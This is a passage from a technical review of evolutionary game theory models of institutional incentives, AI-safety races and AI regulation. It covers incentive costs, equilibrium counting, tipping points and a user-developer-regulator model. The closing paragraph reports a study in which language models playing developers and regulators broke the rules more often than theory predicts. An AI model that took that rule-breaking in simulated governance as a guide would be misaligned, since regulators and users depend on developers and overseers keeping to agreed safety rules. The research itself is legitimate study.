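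In the three-player game with the payoffs above, $\beta=1$ and a target of 70%, paying every cooperator costs about 32 in total, while paying only when there is a single cooperator costs about 107. Under the second scheme, the rewards stop once there are two cooperators. Defection then regains its advantage, and the population often drops back to one cooperator, whom the institution must pay again. Earlier simulations by Han and Long Tran-Thanh found many thresholds that did better than paying everyone, so the high cost here probably comes from stopping the rewards so early.

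The third extension drops the constant payoff gap. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2025; published in *Dynamic Games and Applications* in February 2026) covers all two-player games with two strategies. It also covers the collective-risk game, a model of climate action in which group members may lose their remaining money if too few of them contribute. The paper also corrects a simplification in the 2021 cost formula, which assumes that newcomers are equally likely to appear in either uniform population, even when the target requires one of these populations to be far more common. The new formula weights the two populations by how often each occurs in the long run.

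The formula for the minimum payment has the same form, but $\Delta$, the average gap over all mixed states, replaces $\delta$. The total cost no longer has a usable closed formula. Duong and colleagues prove its limit for very weak selection in every game. For very strong selection, they prove it for prisoner's dilemmas and the collective-risk game, but only when the payment leaves one strategy ahead in every mixed state. Between these limits, they calculate the cost numerically.

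In the examples they plot, the cost of rewards in a prisoner's dilemma still rises, falls and rises again when selection is strong. In the hawk-dove game, where the two strategies tend to coexist, it only rises. In the stag hunt, where each player wants to match the other, it rises and then drops sharply.

### Do the results carry over to the AI race?

The comparison below is an inference from the published formulas, not a result of Duong's or Han's. It covers only AS and AU in a short race and treats the incentive as a direct payment, whereas the race papers model sanctions that slow developers down.

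In a general game, $R$ is the payoff when both players cooperate, $P$ when both defect, $T$ for a lone defector and $S$ for a lone cooperator. The payoff gap is constant only if $R+P=T+S$. In a short race, these payoffs are roughly $R=1$, $S=0$, $T=2s(1-p_r)$ and $P=s(1-p_r)$, in units of $B/2W$. The condition becomes $s(1-p_r)=1$, or $p_r=1-1/s$. This is the lower edge of the dilemma zone, where all-safe and all-unsafe populations earn the same. The 2021 theorem therefore applies directly only at the one level of risk where promoting safety brings developers no gain.

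At other risks the gap can vary a lot with the number of safe teams. With 100 teams, a disaster risk of 0.6 and the payoffs given earlier for a short race ($R=51$, $P=30.6$, $T=60.5$, $S=1.8$), a safe team earns about 29 less per round than an unsafe one when nearly all teams are unsafe, but only about 10 less when nearly all are safe. The formula for general games still gives the minimum payment. To keep the population safe 90% of the time at $\beta=0.1$, an institution must add about 19.8 per round to each safe team's payoff, nearly 40% of what the team earns in an all-safe population.

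The 2026 paper fills only part of the gap, because its strong-selection result holds only for payments below 10 or above 29. At a payment of 19.8, each type of team, safe or unsafe, does better when it is common, so the institution has to calculate the total cost numerically.

The 90% figure is an average over an enormously long time. With a payment of 19.8, the chance that one safe newcomer takes over an all-unsafe population is far below one in a billion, so a regulator who starts with an unsafe industry would see almost no change. Making safety spread from the start takes a payment of about 29 per round. Once safety is the norm, about 10 is enough to maintain it.

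This makes payments that depend on the number of safe teams more attractive in the race than in the donation game. Above a risk of 0.67 (at $s=1.5$), where a safe norm sustains itself, the regulator could eventually stop paying. But to set these payments, the regulator must know how many teams are safe. Duong and Han assume the institution knows this, while developers in the race model can hide unsafe work.

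### Cooperation and social welfare

Minimising the cost of reaching a cooperation target makes sense only if the target is worth reaching, and in later work Duong and Han question whether it is. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) argues for social welfare as the main objective, defined as the population's total payoff minus what the institution spends. *Cooperation versus social welfare* (2026), a review by Han, Song, Duong and colleagues, extends the argument to other mechanisms that sustain cooperation.

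A small calculation shows how the two aims can differ. Suppose the institution spends $\theta$ on each cooperator, who receives only a fraction $a$ of it. If everyone cooperates, each player contributes $b-c-(1-a)\theta$ to welfare. With $b=2$, $c=1$ and 100 players, the institution must spend about $1.02/a$ per cooperator to close the payoff gap. If half of the money is lost, the waste slightly exceeds the gain from cooperation, and welfare would be no lower if everyone defected.

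In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026), Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, including Duong and Han, add welfare to the 2021 model. They prove that the best reward is either zero or close to $-\delta/a$, the amount that just closes the gap, and that a nonzero best reward gets closer to this amount as selection strengthens. Their comparison of rewards and punishment differs sharply from the one based on cost. With 100 players and equally efficient incentives, their condition implies that rewards give higher welfare at any matched budget if at least 9% of the spending reaches its target. A reward stays in the population as income, while a punishment costs both the institution and the offender. In their numerical work, the best punishment was usually zero, but they found an exception when the benefit was 25 times the cost of cooperation.

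Their welfare measure is flawed, however, because it adds up only the steps in which the population is mixed, as the cost formula does, and so ignores everything players earn once they all cooperate. If nothing is lost in the transfer ($a=1$), rewards cost society nothing, so more cooperation should always be better. Yet in the three-player game the measure peaks at $p\approx0.58$, where the population cooperates only about 66% of the time in the long run. Above that point, stronger rewards make the population settle sooner, and the measure counts the shorter mixed period as a loss. For wasteful rewards ($a<1$), a long-run average also puts the best payment at zero or just above $-\delta/a$ when selection is strong, so that result seems more reliable.

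Han and colleagues have a related but broader worry about over-regulation in the race. In the donation game, universal cooperation always gives the highest payoff before the institution's spending is subtracted, so it can be a bad goal only if the incentive costs too much. But in the innovation zone of the race, safety lowers developers' earnings even if the incentive is free.

In the dilemma zone, the cost of the incentive matters too. At a risk of 0.6, universal safety is worth about 20 per team per round. Adding 19.8 to each safe team's payoff would waste more than universal safety is worth if less than about half of the spending reached the teams.

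## Duong's equilibrium analysis, from random games to AI regulation

How soon a regulator could stop paying for safety depends on the break-even mix of safe and unsafe developers. In their earliest work together, Duong and Han asked how many break-even mixes of strategies a game has when nobody knows its payoffs.

### Counting equilibria in random games

Their starting point is the replicator dynamics, equations for a very large population in which a strategy grows if it earns more than average. With two strategies, $A$ and $B$, and a share $x$ of players using $A$, the share changes at the rate

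$$\dot x=x(1-x)(\pi_A-\pi_B),$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are average payoffs. Change stops when everybody plays the same strategy or when both strategies earn the same. A resting point at which every strategy is present is an internal equilibrium.

Suppose that players meet in groups of $d$, and let $\beta_k$ be the amount by which $A$ out-earns $B$ when $k$ of the other $d-1$ members play $A$. Averaging over all possible groups and dividing by $(1-x)^{d-1}$ turns the condition $\pi_A=\pi_B$ into

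$$\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{d-1}{k}\beta_k\,y^k=0,\qquad y=\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

Every internal equilibrium is a positive root of this polynomial. In *On the expected number of equilibria in a multi-player multi-strategy evolutionary game*, Duong and Han (2014) drew the payoffs at random from a normal distribution and calculated the average number of positive roots. This average gives a baseline for judging what is unusual about a particular game, though few real games have random payoffs.

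With two players and two strategies, the equation is $\beta_0+\beta_1y=0$. It has a positive root only if the two coefficients have opposite signs, which happens half of the time. With two players and $n$ strategies, there are $n-1$ linear equations for $n-1$ ratios, and they almost always have exactly one solution. Reversing the sign of all payoff differences against one strategy gives an equally likely game in which that strategy's ratio has the opposite sign. All $2^{n-1}$ patterns of signs are therefore equally likely, and only one is positive throughout, so the expected number of internal equilibria is

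$$\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}.$$

Only one in 512 random games with ten strategies has a mix in which all ten survive. This result followed from earlier work by Han and others, but Duong and Han derived it with a new method that also works for larger groups.

Larger groups are harder because no general formula solves polynomials of degree five or more. Duong and Han avoid solving them by using a theorem on random polynomials that Alan Edelman and Eric Kostlan published in 1995. For two strategies, let $M(t)$ be the variance of the polynomial's value at $y=t$. The expected number of positive roots is then

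$$E=\int_0^\infty\frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{G'(t)}{t}}\,dt,\qquad G(t)=\frac{t\,M'(t)}{M(t)},\qquad M(t)=\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{d-1}{k}^2t^{2k}.$$

For $d=2$, $M(t)=1+t^2$ and the integral is one half, as before. Duong and Han proved that $E$ grows at least as fast as $(d-1)^{1/2}$ and no faster than $(d-1)^{3/4}$. *On the expected number of real roots of random polynomials* (2020) later gave an asymptotic formula, which puts $E$ close to $\sqrt{(d-1)/2}$ for large groups.

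A game with two strategies and $d$ players can have up to $d-1$ internal equilibria, but the chance that it has that many tends to zero as $d$ grows. On average, half of the equilibria are stable, meaning that the population returns to them after a small disturbance.

The number of internal equilibria varies from game to game, and Duong, Tran and Han (2018) derived the probability of each possible number in *On the distribution of the number of internal equilibria*. In a three-player game, the polynomial is a quadratic, which has exactly one positive root when its first and last coefficients have opposite signs. Half of these games therefore have one internal equilibrium. Since the average is 0.77, about 13% have two and 37% have none.

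All of this assumes that a player's payoff depends only on how many others use each strategy. Duong and Han (2023), in *Random evolutionary games and random polynomials*, dropped that assumption in work that appeared in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society A* in 2025. In their asymmetric games, it also matters which position each of the other players occupies. The coefficient of $y^k$ is now a sum of $\binom{d-1}{k}$ independent payoff differences, whereas before it was a single difference multiplied by that number. Its variance falls from $\binom{d-1}{k}^2$ to $\binom{d-1}{k}$, and $M(t)$ simplifies to $(1+t^2)^{d-1}$. The integral then has an exact value, $\sqrt{d-1}/2$. For $n$ strategies, the expected number is

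$$\frac{(d-1)^{(n-1)/2}}{2^{n-1}}.$$

Mathematicians already knew this class of polynomials as the Kostlan–Shub–Smale system, so Duong and Han could use existing results about it. One result is that, with two strategies and many players, the average number of internal equilibria hardly depends on whether the payoffs are normally distributed. The table compares the expected numbers of internal equilibria in the two kinds of game.

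| Players per group | 2 strategies, symmetric | 2 strategies, asymmetric | 4 strategies, symmetric | 4 strategies, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| **3** | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| **5** | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| **10** | 1.84 | 1.50 | 5.66 | 3.38 |

The figures for four strategies and more than two players are less reliable because they depend on the assumption that the payoff differences are independent, even though each difference involves the same reference strategy. Duong and Han call the general case an open problem.

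The results also depend on what is randomised. In *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games*, Song, Duong and Han (2026) studied games between separate populations, a setting they connect with AI governance. With two populations and random payoffs, both populations have a mixed equilibrium in about 22% of games. If the coefficients of the replicator equations are random instead, the figure is 8%, and a regulator who knew nothing about the payoffs would have no obvious reason to prefer either number.

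### The tipping point in the AI race

The race papers do not use random-game counting, but the polynomial method applies to the race because it also works when the payoffs are known. The calculation below is again an inference from the published payoffs for AS and AU in a short race.

Write $q$ for $1-p_r$. In the simplified payoffs used earlier, which leave out $b$ and $c$, a safe team earns 1 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one, and an unsafe team earns $2qs$ and $qs$. If a share $x$ of teams is safe, AS earns $x$ on average and AU earns $qs(1+x)$. The two are equal at

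$$x^*=\frac{qs}{1-qs}.$$

This share lies between 0 and 1 only if $qs$ is below one half, which is the condition $p_r>1-1/(2s)$ given earlier for a safe norm to sustain itself. The advantage of being safe, $x(1-qs)-qs$, then grows with the share of safe teams, so safety dies out if that share starts below $x^*$ and takes over if it starts above. The equilibrium is therefore always an unstable tipping point, whereas an internal equilibrium in a random game has an even chance of being stable.

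With $s=1.5$ and a disaster risk of 0.8, $qs$ is 0.3 and the tipping point is at $0.3/0.7$, or about 43% safe. Including $b$, $c$ and detection at the race paper's standard settings lowers it to 39%. The tipping point is exactly one half at $p_r=1-1/(3s)$, the boundary that risk dominance gives for the compliance zone. In that zone, safe behaviour can spread from a starting share below one half, but the share needed is still close to half when the risk is only just above the boundary.

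In Han and colleagues' model, a finite population can cross the tipping point by chance, which is why safety prevails at a risk of 0.8. But at their standard settings, one safe newcomer has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of converting 99 unsafe teams. An industry that started unsafe would stay unsafe for any practical length of time, even in the compliance zone.

More competitors raise the tipping point. When $N$ teams race, a safe team can win a share of the prize only if all its rivals are safe, so every coefficient of the polynomial is negative except possibly the last. By Descartes' rule of signs, which Duong and colleagues used in 2018 to bound the number of equilibria, a polynomial has no more positive roots than its coefficients have changes of sign. The race therefore has at most one tipping point for any number of teams, whereas random games gain equilibria as groups grow.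 The race has a tipping point only when $p_r>1-1/(Ns)$. The table gives the share of safe teams needed at $s=1.5$.

| Disaster risk $p_r$ | Two teams per race | Five teams per race |
|---|---|---|
| **0.6** | safety always loses | safety always loses |
| **0.7** | 82% | safety always loses |
| **0.8** | 43% | safety always loses |
| **0.9** | 18% | 87% |
| **0.95** | 8% | 66% |

At a risk of 0.9, a campaign that converted a third of developers would succeed in two-team races and fail in five-team races.

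### Regulators with interests of their own

In these calculations, and in the work on incentive costs, the modeller sets the regulator's behaviour. *Trust AI Regulation?* models regulators as players too. The paper came out of a workshop on modelling AI governance that the Future of Life Institute funded. The 2024 preprint lists its eleven authors alphabetically and doesn't state who did what, so Duong's contribution is unclear.

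The model has three populations: users, developers and regulators. One member of each takes part in every game. A user decides whether to trust and adopt an AI system, a developer whether to make it safe, and a regulator whether to enforce the rules. If the user adopts the system, the payoffs are as follows.

| Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
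| safe | enforces | $b_U$ | $b_P-c_P$ | $b_R-c_R$ |
| safe | shirks | $b_U$ | $b_P-c_P$ | $b_R$ |
| unsafe | enforces | $\varepsilon b_U$ | $b_P-u$ | $b_R-c_R-v$ |
| unsafe | shirks | $\varepsilon b_U$ | $b_P$ | $b_R$ |

Safety costs the developer $c_P$, enforcement costs the regulator $c_R$, and punishing an offender costs the regulator a further $v$ and the offender $u$. The number $\varepsilon$ measures the effect of unsafe AI on users, and is positive if they still gain something and negative if it harms them. If the user does not adopt the system, nobody earns anything, but safe developers and enforcing regulators still pay $c_P$ and $c_R$.

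Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the shares of trusting users, safe developers and enforcing regulators. The replicator equations are

$$\begin{aligned}\dot x&=x(1-x)\,b_U\,[y+\varepsilon(1-y)],\\ \dot y&=y(1-y)\,(uxz-c_P),\\ \dot z&=z(1-z)\,[-c_R-x(1-y)v].\end{aligned}$$

The last bracket is always negative. A regulator receives $b_R$ whenever users adopt AI, whether or not it enforces anything, so enforcement only adds costs and dies out. Without enforcement, safe developers bear the extra cost $c_P$ without any benefit, so they die out too. Users then adopt unsafe AI if $\varepsilon$ is positive and avoid AI if it is negative. Raising the fine doesn't change this outcome because no regulator imposes it.

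### Why rewards for regulators produce cycles

The first remedy in the paper is a reward $b_{fo}$ for each unsafe developer that a regulator catches. The regulator's bracket becomes $-c_R+x(1-y)(b_{fo}-v)$, which is positive when the reward is large enough and there are enough offenders. But if all developers are safe, there is nobody to catch, so enforcement is again a pure cost and regulators stop enforcing. Unsafe developers then return, and catching them becomes profitable again.

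The preprint describes the result as a stable limit cycle, a loop that attracts nearby paths, which seems not quite right. When all users trust, only developers and regulators still change, and each group's payoffs depend only on what the other group does. Song and colleagues show that a mixed equilibrium in a game of this kind never attracts the population. Here the population circles the equilibrium on one of many closed loops, depending on where it starts. The swings therefore do not settle to a standard size, and a large early scandal could lead to large swings that persist.

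The averages over a loop don't depend on where it starts. Developers are safe $1-c_R/(b_{fo}-v)$ of the time, and regulators enforce $c_P/u$ of the time. With the preprint's values ($c_P=c_R=0.5$, $u=1.5$ and $b_{fo}-v=1.5$), these shares are two thirds and one third. Doubling the fine $u$ would halve average enforcement and leave average safety unchanged, because a larger fine deters developers with less enforcement, and regulators respond by enforcing less. Doubling the net reward $b_{fo}-v$ would raise average safety to five sixths.

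One of the preprint's stability results is also wrong. It lists the state in which users trust, developers are safe and regulators shirk as stable when $\varepsilon$ is negative and $u$ exceeds $c_P$. A state is stable only if small numbers of deviants die out in every population. Here an unsafe developer saves $c_P$ and escapes punishment, so unsafe developers spread. Formally, one eigenvalue is $c_P$, which is positive for any $\varepsilon$. The preprint calls the same state unstable for positive $\varepsilon$. Its simulation that reaches this state probably shows a long pause before safety breaks down.

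### Users who check the regulator

The second remedy is conditional trust: users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation for enforcement. A regulator that shirks then loses its income. The equations for users and regulators become

$$\begin{aligned}\dot x&=x(1-x)\,b_U\,z\,[y+\varepsilon(1-y)],\\ \dot z&=z(1-z)\,[-c_R+b_Rx+(b_{fo}-v)x(1-y)].\end{aligned}$$

The preprint omits the stability analysis for this version, but the desirable state is easy to check. Suppose that all users trust conditionally, all developers are safe and all regulators enforce. A user who stops adopting AI loses $b_U$. A developer who turns unsafe saves $c_P$ and pays $u$, and a regulator who shirks saves $c_R$ and loses $b_R$. The state is therefore stable when

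$$u>c_P\quad\text{and}\quad b_R>c_R.$$

This remedy avoids the cycles because its condition does not depend on the reward for catching offenders. The condition also agrees with the paper's simulations of 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators, in which $b_R=4$, $u=1.5$ and $c_P=0.5$. At an enforcement cost of 0.5, both inequalities hold, and conditional trust produces safe development and adoption at every level of reward. At a cost of 5, the second inequality fails and conditional trust no longer works. If unsafe AI would still have been mildly useful, conditional trust even leaves users worse off, because they refuse products they would otherwise have adopted.

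Even if a state is stable, a population may not reach it. Conditional users adopt nothing if no regulator enforces, and in a wholly unsafe industry regulators start to gain from enforcement only once $x(b_R+b_{fo}-v)$ exceeds $c_R$. At the lower cost, with $v=0.5$ and no reward, this requires at least one user in seven to be willing to trust a good regulator.

The model also assumes that users can tell good regulators from bad ones, and the safe state depends on this. If a shirking regulator passes for a good one with probability $m$, the second condition becomes $(1-m)b_R>c_R$. With an enforcement cost of 0.5, the safe state survives unless shirkers go undetected more than seven-eighths of the time. With a cost of 3, it is lost if they go undetected a quarter of the time. If evaluating advanced AI is expensive, regulation would therefore need well-informed users as well as well-funded regulators.

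The incentive also depends on how a regulator is funded. It works for private auditors whose income rises with adoption. A public agency on a fixed budget would lose no income if users stayed away, so conditional trust alone would not make it enforce the rules.

### The missing race, the media and language models

*Trust AI Regulation?* states that its model "does not fully capture the race dynamics between AI companies". The model includes no speed or prize, and a developer's payoff does not depend on other developers. Safety has a fixed cost $c_P$, whereas in the dilemma zone of a short race, a team loses the most payoff by being safe when nearly all the others are unsafe. The condition $u>c_P$ leaves out this effect, so it probably understates the penalties needed to make an unsafe industry safe.

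Later papers examine who could inform the users. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir et al., 2026), whose 15 authors include Duong and Han, adds the media to the three groups. Media outlets can investigate developers or regulators and advise users whom to trust, which could partly replace formal regulation where it is weak. But good reporting costs money, so the media face much the same incentive problem as the regulators they watch.

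Alessio Buscemi and colleagues, again including Duong and Han, tested the three-group model in 2025 by having language models play the users, developers and regulators. The language models trusted less and broke the rules more often than the evolutionary model predicts. Rewards for regulators helped when users trusted fully, but conditional trust sometimes made cooperation worse, contrary to the theory. The results also varied with the language model used, so they are better evidence of how such models play than of how real users would respond to a regulator's reputation.
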